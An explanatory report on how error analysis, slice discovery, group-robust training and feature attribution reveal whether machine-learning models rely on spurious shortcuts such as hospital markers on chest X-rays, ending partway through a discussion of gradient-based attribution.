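# Using error analysis and debugging to check whether a model learns causal rather than spurious features

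## What causal, spurious and shortcut features are

A machine-learning model learns to make predictions from examples that come with the right answer, or label. Error analysis means studying the cases the model gets wrong, and debugging means tracing a fault to its source and fixing it. Developers use both to check whether a model scores well by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. This problem occurs with photographs, text, medical scans and loan records. Here, a feature is any property of the input that a model could use, from a single pixel to the shape of a lung.

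### Two hospitals and two models

Suppose a dataset contains chest X-rays from 500 patients at hospital A and 500 at hospital B. Pneumonia is present in 450 of the patients at A and 50 of those at B. Each hospital puts its own small marker on its films. One model uses only the marker, so it predicts "pneumonia" for every film from A and "healthy" for every film from B. Another model uses the lungs and is right for 85% of both sick and healthy patients at each hospital.

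| Group | Patients | Marker model correct | Lung model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 450 | 100% | 85% |
| Healthy, hospital A | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| Sick, hospital B | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 450 | 100% | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 85% |

A developer who compares the averages will pick the marker model, even though it is wrong about every healthy patient at A and every sick patient at B. At a site where half the patients with each marker are ill, the marker model's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level, while the lung model's stays at 85%. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a distribution shift. The first four rows of the table are groups, which are sets of examples that share a label and a value of some attribute, here the hospital. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does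 worst, which is 0% for the marker model and 85% for the lung model.

The example simplifies a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients from these two systems by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on X-rays from both reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same pool, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. Knowing the hospital doesn't help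 to rank patients within it, so a good part of the pooled score probably came from telling the two hospitals apart.

A separate network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the films from these two systems. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient, visible in the corner of the image. The token has since become a common example of the problem, and papers that cite it, including Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe the pneumonia model as relying on it. However, the heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals. Cropping out the token is also unlikely to hide the hospital, because in a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each film were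 individually enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

### Core, causal and spurious features

A small causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, helps to say what is wrong with the marker. Suppose that hospital A serves a district where few people have had a vaccine against pneumonia, and hospital B one where most have:

> district → vaccination → pneumonia → shadow on the lung
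>
> district → hospital → marker on the film

The marker and the disease are correlated because the district affects both. Statisticians call this kind of common cause a confounder. Moving a marker from one film to another doesn't change who has the disease.

A causal feature is one whose change would change the true outcome. Vaccination is one example, and income in a loan file may be another, since a borrower who earns more may be more likely to repay. A borrower who only rewords the application to get a better prediction is gaming the model. A core feature is part of the task as its designers intend it, whether it is a cause or an effect of the label. The shadow on the lung is a core feature. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task, so the correlation can fail in other data. The marker is spurious, and it becomes a shortcut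 once a trained model relies on it. For photographs, *Salient ImageNet* (2021) distinguishes core from spurious features by the definition of the object. Core features are always part of that definition, while spurious ones tend to appear beside the object, as fingers do in pictures of sticking plasters.

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, discuss Waterbirds, a standard test set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. The background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, but if the task is to sort the birds by habitat, the background is core and the plumage is spurious. Steinmann and colleagues also ask where a spurious link comes from. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so careful random sampling would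 not remove the link between the two. It would remove the link between waterbirds and a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures, because that link is an accident of how the pictures were collected.

A feature isn't core just because the disease causes it. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. The disease leads to the tube, and the link between the two may hold in every hospital. But a model that relies on tubes would miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

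Researchers often call core features "causal", but the term is loose for images. Erasing the shadow from the film would not cure the patient's pneumonia, so by the strict test the shadow is no more a cause of the disease than the marker is. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call this kind of prediction anticausal, because the model works backwards from effect to cause. In their example, a writer's intention to write a 7 produces the strokes, and the model infers the intention from them.

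Whether a model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects matters when conditions change. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect to change when the cause becomes more or less common, but the inference from effect back to cause does change. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray at A and at B, but when the lung model reports pneumonia, it is right 98% of the time at A and only 39% of the time at B, because sick patients are much more common at A. A model that predicts an effect from its causes avoids this particular problem, and under further assumptions theorists can guarantee that causal predictors withstand large shifts.

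Researchers disagree about whether the label causes the image. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes three views of digit recognition: the label causes the image, the image causes the label, or a hidden third factor causes both. The answer may depend largely on what "label" means. In the pneumonia study, the labels came from radiologists' written reports, so the image helped produce the label, though not the disease. *Causality matters in medical imaging* recommends drawing a causal diagram for each task, which at least lets others see and dispute the assumptions.

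Most researchers do not define spurious correlations causally. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it fails to generalise to new data (44% of papers). Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it does harm (28%) or that a human would not use it (18%), and some papers gave several reasons. A correlation can be spurious by one criterion but not by another. For example, the phase of the moon drives both tides and bright nights, so the link between them is not causal, but it is stable enough to predict tides. This report defines its terms by relevance to the task and treats the risk of failure on new data as a consequence of relying on irrelevant features.

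### Causing the outcome and causing the prediction

The word "causal" can also describe what causes a model's prediction, as opposed to what causes something in the world. The marker does not cause pneumonia, but it may cause a model to predict pneumonia, and a developer can settle that by experiment. If the developer swaps A's marker for B's on the same film, the marker model's prediction flips while the lung model's does not. Vaccination affects who falls ill but has no direct influence on either model, since neither receives it as an input. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), a paper on explaining AI systems, calls the distinction between causes in the world and causes of a prediction crucial and easily overlooked.

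Reliance, the degree to which a model's output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed, is therefore a causal fact about the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats it this way, describing the model as a function *f* of several inputs and measuring how much each input contributes to the gap between the output for one case and the average output, *f*(x) − E[*f*(X)]. The usual method keeps some inputs at their actual values and averages over the others. Such an experiment can show that a model relies on the marker, but not that the marker is spurious, because that takes knowledge of the disease and of what the model is for.

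### Why training favours shortcuts and tests miss them

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model's parameters θ so as to make the average loss over the *n* training examples as small as possible. The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction for an input *x* lies from its label *y*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;\,x_i,\,y_i)$$

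This formula does not distinguish a lung from a marker. If the loss is the error rate, it is 0.10 for the marker model and 0.15 for the lung model, so training favors the marker model.

A model that can use both the marker and this lung reading, and is trained to make as few mistakes as possible, would give exactly the same answers as the marker model. At hospital A, 61% of patients with a clear lung reading are still ill, because 90% of all patients there are ill and the reading misses 15% of them. The most accurate verdict is therefore "pneumonia" even when the reading is clear. By the same arithmetic, the most accurate verdict at hospital B is always "healthy". If the loss scored probabilities, the model could lower it by using the lung reading to adjust its confidence, but its verdicts at a 50% threshold would be the same.

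Shortcuts are also often easier to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated the training pictures by shape, number of white pixels or position. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. They argue that this is partly because cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

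Ease of learning is only one reason models rely on shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues note that models also tend towards a shortcut when the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. Very large networks can also memorise the few training examples that contradict the shortcut instead of learning the core feature, which in the hospital example would mean memorising 100 films. Collecting more data does not reliably help, as Geirhos and colleagues observe that systematic biases persist in very large datasets.

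Test data seldom expose any of this, because developers usually obtain them by setting aside a random part of the same collection. Another 1,000 films from A and B would again give about 90% and 85%. Zech and colleagues deliberately produced the effect by drawing cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varying how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two while keeping the overall rate constant. When 5% of patients from each had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new films from the same two systems and 0.732 on films from a third system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on films from the original two systems and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana films. A developer who tested only on films from the original two systems would therefore have chosen the model that did worse in Indiana.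 The Indiana set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.641 is rough, but its 95% confidence interval (0.552 to 0.730) is still far below 0.899.

The validation data, which developers use to choose between models and settings, usually has the same bias. A shortcut can therefore go undetected during model selection as well as final testing, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

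Researchers sometimes call this phenomenon the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to changes in its trainer's posture and face, which the trainer made unknowingly as the taps reached the right number.

### Two standard repairs

Developers who know the groups can change what training rewards. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss in whichever group fares worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to large neural networks. With *g* standing for a group and *n*<sub>g</sub> for the number of training examples in it, the aim becomes:

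$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;\,x_i,\,y_i)$$

In the hospital example, the marker model now scores 1.00 because it misclassifies every healthy patient at A. The lung model still scores 0.15, so training selects it.

Group DRO may not help when a large network can memorise its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. A large network can memorise them all, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves Group DRO with nothing to correct. Worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 41.1% with both ordinary training and Group DRO. The researchers then added a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly.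 With this penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. Group DRO's average accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

The other repair replaces only the network's last layer. A neural network turns its input into a long list of internal values, and the last layer weights and combines these to give an answer. In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, discard the last layer and fit a new one on a small set in which every group is the same size. For the hospitals, 50 films from each of the four groups would do, preferably films that were not used to train the network. In this set the marker predicts the correct answer exactly half the time, so giving it weight would not make the new layer more accurate.

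This can work only if the rest of the network has encoded the core feature, meaning that its internal values contain information about that feature whether or not the output depends on it. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird stood on its usual background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. It could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. On the standard version of Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, and on CelebA from 46.9% to 88.3%. Mean accuracy fell by about four points on each.

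Retraining the last layer can help even when nobody has balanced the groups. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that it helped when the fresh data had a better balance of groups than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. They first suspected that a network's internal values cluster too tightly on its training data and that retraining on fresh data corrects this, but their experiments did not support that explanation.

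A better worst-group score also doesn't prove that a model has stopped relying on spurious correlations. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to these correlations.

Both repairs require someone to have already suspected the marker and recorded it, for every training film with Group DRO and for the small balanced set with last-layer retraining. Delzer and Bender tested the two methods under conditions closer to those in medicine, with little data and a very strong spurious link. The need for group labels was a serious obstacle, since annotating by hand is often infeasible. The validation data also had so few examples from the smallest groups that choosing between models became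 unreliable. If hospital A had sent 5 healthy patients instead of 50, a single film would change that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

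## The view that a model's errors reveal its shortcuts

The argument for starting with a model's mistakes is that a spurious feature gives the wrong answer wherever it disagrees with the label. If a model relies on such a shortcut, its errors should be concentrated in those examples, and whatever the examples share should point to the shortcut. The marker model's 100 errors are exactly the 50 healthy patients at hospital A and the 50 sick patients at hospital B. The lung model makes 150 errors, but they are spread across all four groups in proportion to the groups' sizes.

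Errors are also convenient evidence because anyone who has tested a model already has a list of them, and can read it without access to the model's internals and without guessing the shortcut beforehand. This last advantage matters most for models trained on very large datasets. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures after training on material from across the web. Nobody can label every potentially spurious feature in such data, so they started from questions that one of these models, GPT-4o, had answered wrongly.

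### Reading errors by hand

For the marker model, a reviewer might draw 40 errors at random from held-out films and write down what they have in common, such as the patient's age, the angle of the picture or any text in the corner. About half would show healthy patients with A's marker and half sick patients with B's. This pattern is only a lead, because a property common among the errors may be just as common among the correct predictions. The reviewer must therefore record the property for all the films and compare error rates with and without it.

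The pattern appears only when the reviewer's table groups films by both hospital and diagnosis. The error rate is then 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two. A table by hospital alone hides this because the model is wrong about 10% of films from A and 10% from B. A table by diagnosis alone also hides it because the model is wrong about 10% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The table also needs a column for the marker, which hospital records may not supply. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in groups defined by factors such as site-specific artefacts, which don't always match the information developers have.

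The last step is to check whether the difference could be due to chance. Chance is clearly not the explanation when a model gets 50 out of 50 wrong, but a small group can easily have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a model errs on 10% of films of every kind, and a developer finds a group of five films with three errors. The probability of three or more errors in five is only 0.9%, but a developer who checks 100 separate groups of five has a 58% chance of finding at least one that bad. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of groups checked. Three errors in five would then fail the test, and four would just pass.

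*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares this correction with two others for Slice Finder, a tool that searches for slices, or sets of similar examples on which a model errs unusually often. It favours a method called alpha-investing, which takes advantage of the tool testing the slices most likely to be real problems first. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds a different test. If an attribute causes a model to fail, errors should become steadily more likely as the attribute gets stronger, so a high error rate in one subgroup is not enough to show that the attribute is the cause.

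Manual review of a chest X-ray model's mistakes exposed a serious shortcut in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist found that many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed belonged to patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every film of a collapsed lung in the test set by whether it showed a drain, and 80% did. The model's overall AUC of 0.87 had hidden the difference between 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

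A high error rate doesn't by itself prove a shortcut, because some cases are harder than others. In the same study, a model for hip fractures caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a gap that can be explained without a spurious feature. Collapsed lungs without drains might also be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) later found that a model's confidence in a collapsed lung was higher on films with drains even among patients without a collapsed lung. Reliance on drains would explain that difference in a way that the difficulty of the cases would not.

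Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that the method also depends on an auditor, who has to recognise the pattern by eye and may miss a group that is rare but medically important.

### Searching for slices automatically

Automated methods do part of this work. According to Olesen and colleagues, most of them turn each input into a list of numbers, often the internal values of the network being tested, and sometimes compress the list. They then cluster similar inputs and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them. A person still has to look at the worst clusters and describe what they contain.

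Olesen and colleagues tried this on models for two lung conditions. For collapsed lung, it recovered the drain shortcut. For atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, the best and worst slices seemed to differ in how often heart monitor cables crossed the film. To check, the researchers labelled 100 films from each slice. The labellers were not radiologists, but cables are easy to see. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the films in the worst slice and 10% of those in the best. Among patients with it, the pattern reversed, at 50% in the worst slice and 99% in the best. A shortcut should produce this pattern, because relying on cables leads to correct answers when the disease is present and errors when it is absent.

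Barlow, a method from Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, looks for short rules instead of clusters. It works in five steps:

1. Run each picture through a second network and record its last internal values as features. This network has had adversarial training, which means training on inputs slightly altered to make the model err. People find the features of such networks easier to interpret.
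2. Take one class at a time. Grouping pictures by true label shows what the model misses, and grouping them by prediction shows its false alarms.
3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the model errs.
4. Train a decision tree, at most three questions deep, to predict the errors from those features.
5. Keep the tree's end points, or leaves, that have both a high error rate and a fair share of all the errors, and show a person pictures of the features that define them.

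For a leaf *C*, the two quantities in the last step are the error rate (ER) and the error coverage (EC):

$$\mathrm{ER}(C)=\frac{\text{errors in }C}{\text{examples in }C},\qquad \mathrm{EC}(C)=\frac{\text{errors in }C}{\text{all errors in the group}}$$

Coverage keeps the method from reporting a handful of odd pictures. In the hospital example, the marker model's error rate among healthy patients is 10%. A tree that split on A's marker would produce a leaf of 50 films with error rate and coverage both at 100%.

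Singla and colleagues applied Barlow to a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With trees of one question, and pictures grouped by true label, they found the following:

| Class | Condition | Error rate for the class | Error rate in the leaf | Rise, in points | Share of the class's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | Water present | 65.92% | 75.64% | 9.72 | 48% |
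| Monastery | Greenery absent | 38.61% | 63.45% | 24.84 | 35% |
| Purse | Buckle absent | 30.85% | 41.79% | 10.94 | 64% |

They treat water and greenery as spurious. They call the buckle an overemphasised feature because it is part of a purse, but the model relies on it so heavily that it fails on purses without one. In the terms used here, the buckle is a core feature. For monasteries they suggest adding pictures with more varied backgrounds, and for purses, masking the buckle in training pictures. A person has to decide whether a feature is spurious or overemphasised, because the tree does not distinguish between the two.

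The evidence is stronger for some rules than for others. The rise for maillots falls just short of the 10 points the researchers required when counting useful leaves across all the classes. Because the features come from a second network, the features in a rule accompany the first network's errors, but the first network may not use them. Monasteries without greenery could be harder to classify for some other reason, such as an unusual camera angle. Singla and colleagues call their analysis correlational and suggest causal tests as the next step.

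d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search the tested network's own last hidden layer. Their method assumes that a network gives similar inputs similar internal values, and looks for a region where the average loss is as high as possible. If *x*<sub>i</sub> stands for the internal values of example *i* and ℓ<sub>i</sub> for its loss, the search chooses a centre μ and a sharpness τ to solve:

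$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{with}\quad k_i=\max\!\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i k_i\ge S$$

The weight *k*<sub>i</sub> is 1 at the centre of the region and falls to 0 at its edge. The minimum size *S* keeps the region from shrinking to the single worst example, and the researchers set it at 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. After finding one region, they reduce the losses of the examples inside it and search again.

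On Amazon reviews, the first region consisted of Spanish reviews, which a model trained only on English sentences consistently classified as negative. The individual reviews with the highest losses were much less useful because almost all of them had the wrong label. One called a CD "a waste of money" but had four or five stars. On chest X-rays, the method picked out films with an "R" at the side, although these were also easy to spot in a plain list of the worst errors.

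The Spotlight can fail when a network has learned a spurious background because, as d'Eon and colleagues warn, the network may represent little else. In the extreme case, if the marker model's internal values describe only the marker, all the films from A lie together, 450 right and 50 wrong, and so do all the films from B. Each region then has an error rate of 10%, the same as the whole collection, so the search finds nothing. Barlow and the method of Olesen and colleagues avoid this problem by separating sick from healthy patients before they look for slices.

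Another way around the problem is to describe the inputs without using the network. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that training teaches networks to suppress the irregularities that may cause their errors. They grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and mix of labels, sometimes almost twice as much. But they could not readily trace the differences to anything visible in the X-rays or to who the patients were, so a developer would know on which X-rays the model is less reliable, but not why.

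*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to find slices and explain why the model fails on them. It requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. For the examples the model gets wrong, the method switches each concept on and off and measures how much the predicted label changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect in each class. It then clusters the errors by the model's confidence in those concepts, favouring clusters whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. It describes each slice by the concepts that would do most to move an example out of it.

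The researchers scored the method on datasets with known problem groups. For each group, they found the best-matching slice. Each cell below gives Precision@10, which is the share of that slice's ten most typical members that belong to the group, followed by the share for the whole slice. The comparison includes GEORGE, which clusters each class separately, and Domino, which clusters examples together with their labels and the model's predictions. All results are for concept bottleneck models that learned concepts and labels together.

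| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| GEORGE | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.41 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.72 |
| Domino | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.40 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.86 |

Here the CelebA task is to predict sex, and the spurious attributes are hair colour and make-up. In MetaShift, cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Some of CB-SLICE's lead probably comes from using only errors, as Konforti and colleagues suggest, since the other methods also sort through correct predictions.

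Its explanations can go beyond the group researchers already had in mind. On Waterbirds, the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not decide the outcome. One slice held landbirds that the model had wrongly classified as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, and no medium-sized bird beside a lake is a landbird. However, somebody must supply the concepts. The researchers gave the Waterbirds model 112 concepts for parts of birds and added the backgrounds. A concept bottleneck model for X-rays with no concept for the marker could not identify the marker as the cause of a slice.

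### Using errors without interpreting them

A developer who only wants a better model may not need to know what the errors have in common. Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, treats a first model's errors as stand-ins for unknown groups. It trains one model in the ordinary way, but stops early so that the model can't memorise the exceptions. It collects the training examples that this model gets wrong in an error set *E*, and then trains a second model that counts each of them λ times:

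$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

If the first model is the marker model, *E* contains its 100 errors, 50 from each of the two small groups. With λ = 9, each of the four groups has a total weight equal to 450 films. The marker is now right only half the time, while the lung reading is still right 85% of the time, so training favours the lung reading even though it uses no information about hospitals.

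On Waterbirds, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO, which uses group labels. On CelebA's hair-colour task, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. Across four datasets, two of them text, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO.

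The errors only roughly identified the examples that contradict the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ordinary training did worst. These made up only 19.1% of the set, though this was far above their 1.2% share of the training data. Replacing each error with a random example from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy (86.0%), so the mix of groups in the error set matters, not the individual examples. Some errors that did not contradict the shortcut were also useful. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, perhaps because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data.

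Wrong labels are a bigger worry, because a model that has learned the right feature will be marked wrong on a mislabelled example, and JTT will then give the bad label extra weight. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that Waterbirds contains mislabelled pictures. The Amazon reviews show that such cases can dominate a list of the worst errors.

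JTT still needs some group labels. The results above depend on choosing its settings, including λ and when to stop the first model, by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When the researchers chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation pictures were enough to reach 86.9%, though half as many gave 76.0%. But even labelling a small set requires knowing which attribute to record. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) makes the same criticism of many methods of this type, whose tests assume that the developer already knows the relevant groups.

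### When the test data share the bias

Critics of error analysis object that a shortcut causes few errors in data with the same bias as the training set, and that a more reliable shortcut causes fewer. If the marker agreed with the diagnosis in 99% of films instead of 90%, the marker model would be 99% accurate. A random test set of 200 films would then contain two counterexamples on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. If the marker always agreed with the diagnosis, the model would make no errors to analyse, although its answers would still depend on the marker.

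Automated searches also need enough failures to form a cluster. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained models to detect collapsed lungs on data in which medical devices were correlated with the absence of the disease. They built test sets in which 20% of the films came from the group that the shortcut harms. In the slices their method found, the Precision@10 for films with devices was 0.57 using images alone and 0.64 at best. The baseline, the share of such films among all errors, was already 0.47, so the search added only modestly to it even with plenty of failures. In a separate experiment with wrong labels, only three of seven versions of the method beat this kind of baseline, and all of them improved when the share of problem films rose to 30%.

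Published results can therefore overstate how well these methods work. Delzer and Bender observe that earlier evaluations often used validation data with many examples of the rare groups, which makes tuning easier than it would be in a hospital. In the official Waterbirds validation set, for instance, bird and background are not linked at all. Konforti and colleagues drew a new validation set from the training data to preserve the bias, which makes their Waterbirds scores more informative.

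Defenders of error analysis reply that the fault lies with the test data, and that developers can collect better data, for example from other sites. Films from Indiana exposed the weakness of Zech and colleagues' network. Halimi and colleagues likewise trained on films from one source and looked for failures in three others. Testing on films from other sites works when the spurious link differs between sites, as it does for a hospital's own marker. It would help much less with chest drains, whose link with collapsed lungs may hold everywhere. The radiologist could find that shortcut in a single collection because one in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had no drain.

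The other source is rare cases that developers collect on purpose, such as healthy patients from hospital A. Developers who already suspect the marker can look for these cases directly. Yang and colleagues found such cases without suspecting a particular feature beforehand, though this took a lot of filtering. They asked GPT-4o 55,911 questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, an umbrella led the model to say that it was raining although the sun was visible. The researchers then generated pictures with and without each suspected feature. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present.

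On the original 124 questions, 15 models of the time scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from random guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. GPT-4o's low score is partly due to selection, since it had already failed these questions, but the other models also did badly. Only about 1% of the original errors remained after filtering. Shortcuts may also have caused some of the errors that were filtered out, because GPT-4o did the first round of screening and could have missed them.

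*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of biased test data by using no test data. It searches for descriptions that make the classifier most confident in a given class. Language models write and revise the descriptions, and an image generator turns them into images for the classifier. For waterbirds, the search finds cues such as "water". Because it looks for what raises the classifier's confidence, it can find such cues even when the classifier has made no visible errors.

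## The view that one must see which features the model uses

A model that relies on a shortcut is usually right, but for the wrong reason. The marker model classifies 900 of the 1,000 films correctly, and those 900 predictions depend on the marker as much as the 100 errors do. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should examine which features a model uses in its correct predictions as well as in its mistakes. A developer who could see those features would find the marker before any hospital installed the model, even if the marker agreed with the diagnosis in every test film.

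As with the pneumonia networks, a test on held-out data can favour the worse of two models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Message headers and authors' names often revealed a post's subject. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. A second classifier, trained after many of these clues were removed from the training posts, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

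Ribeiro and colleagues point out that participants in an earlier study looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing the problem. For their own study, they recruited crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning and showed them the words that had most influenced each classifier on a handful of posts. The workers were good at picking the classifier that would do better on the web pages. In another experiment, workers crossed out words that they thought the classifier should ignore, and retraining without those words improved accuracy on the web pages. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes per classifier.

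### How attribution divides up a prediction

An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. Developers compute attributions for the words in a text, the pixels in an image and even the properties of a program that a malware detector has flagged. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from two features. The first, *m*, is 1 if the film has hospital A's marker and 0 if it has B's. The second, *s*, is the density of any shadow on the lung, from 0 to 1:

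$$F(m,s)=0.05+0.60\,m+0.30\,s$$

A film from A with a moderate shadow (*m* = 1, *s* = 0.5) gets a probability of 0.80. To divide this up, the developer needs a baseline, which is another input to compare it with. A film from B with clear lungs (*m* = 0, *s* = 0) gets 0.05. Each feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by its change from the baseline:

| Feature | Baseline | This film | Weight | Attribution |
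|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shadow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | | 0.75 |

The total equals the difference between 0.80 and 0.05. If the patient has pneumonia, the prediction is correct, but four-fifths of the rise in probability came from the marker.

A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly, but this varies from one input to another. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method based on the gradient there attributes none of the output to *x*, although *x* caused the whole rise. A network's output may be flat in the same way once the marker has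 brought the predicted probability of pneumonia close to 1.

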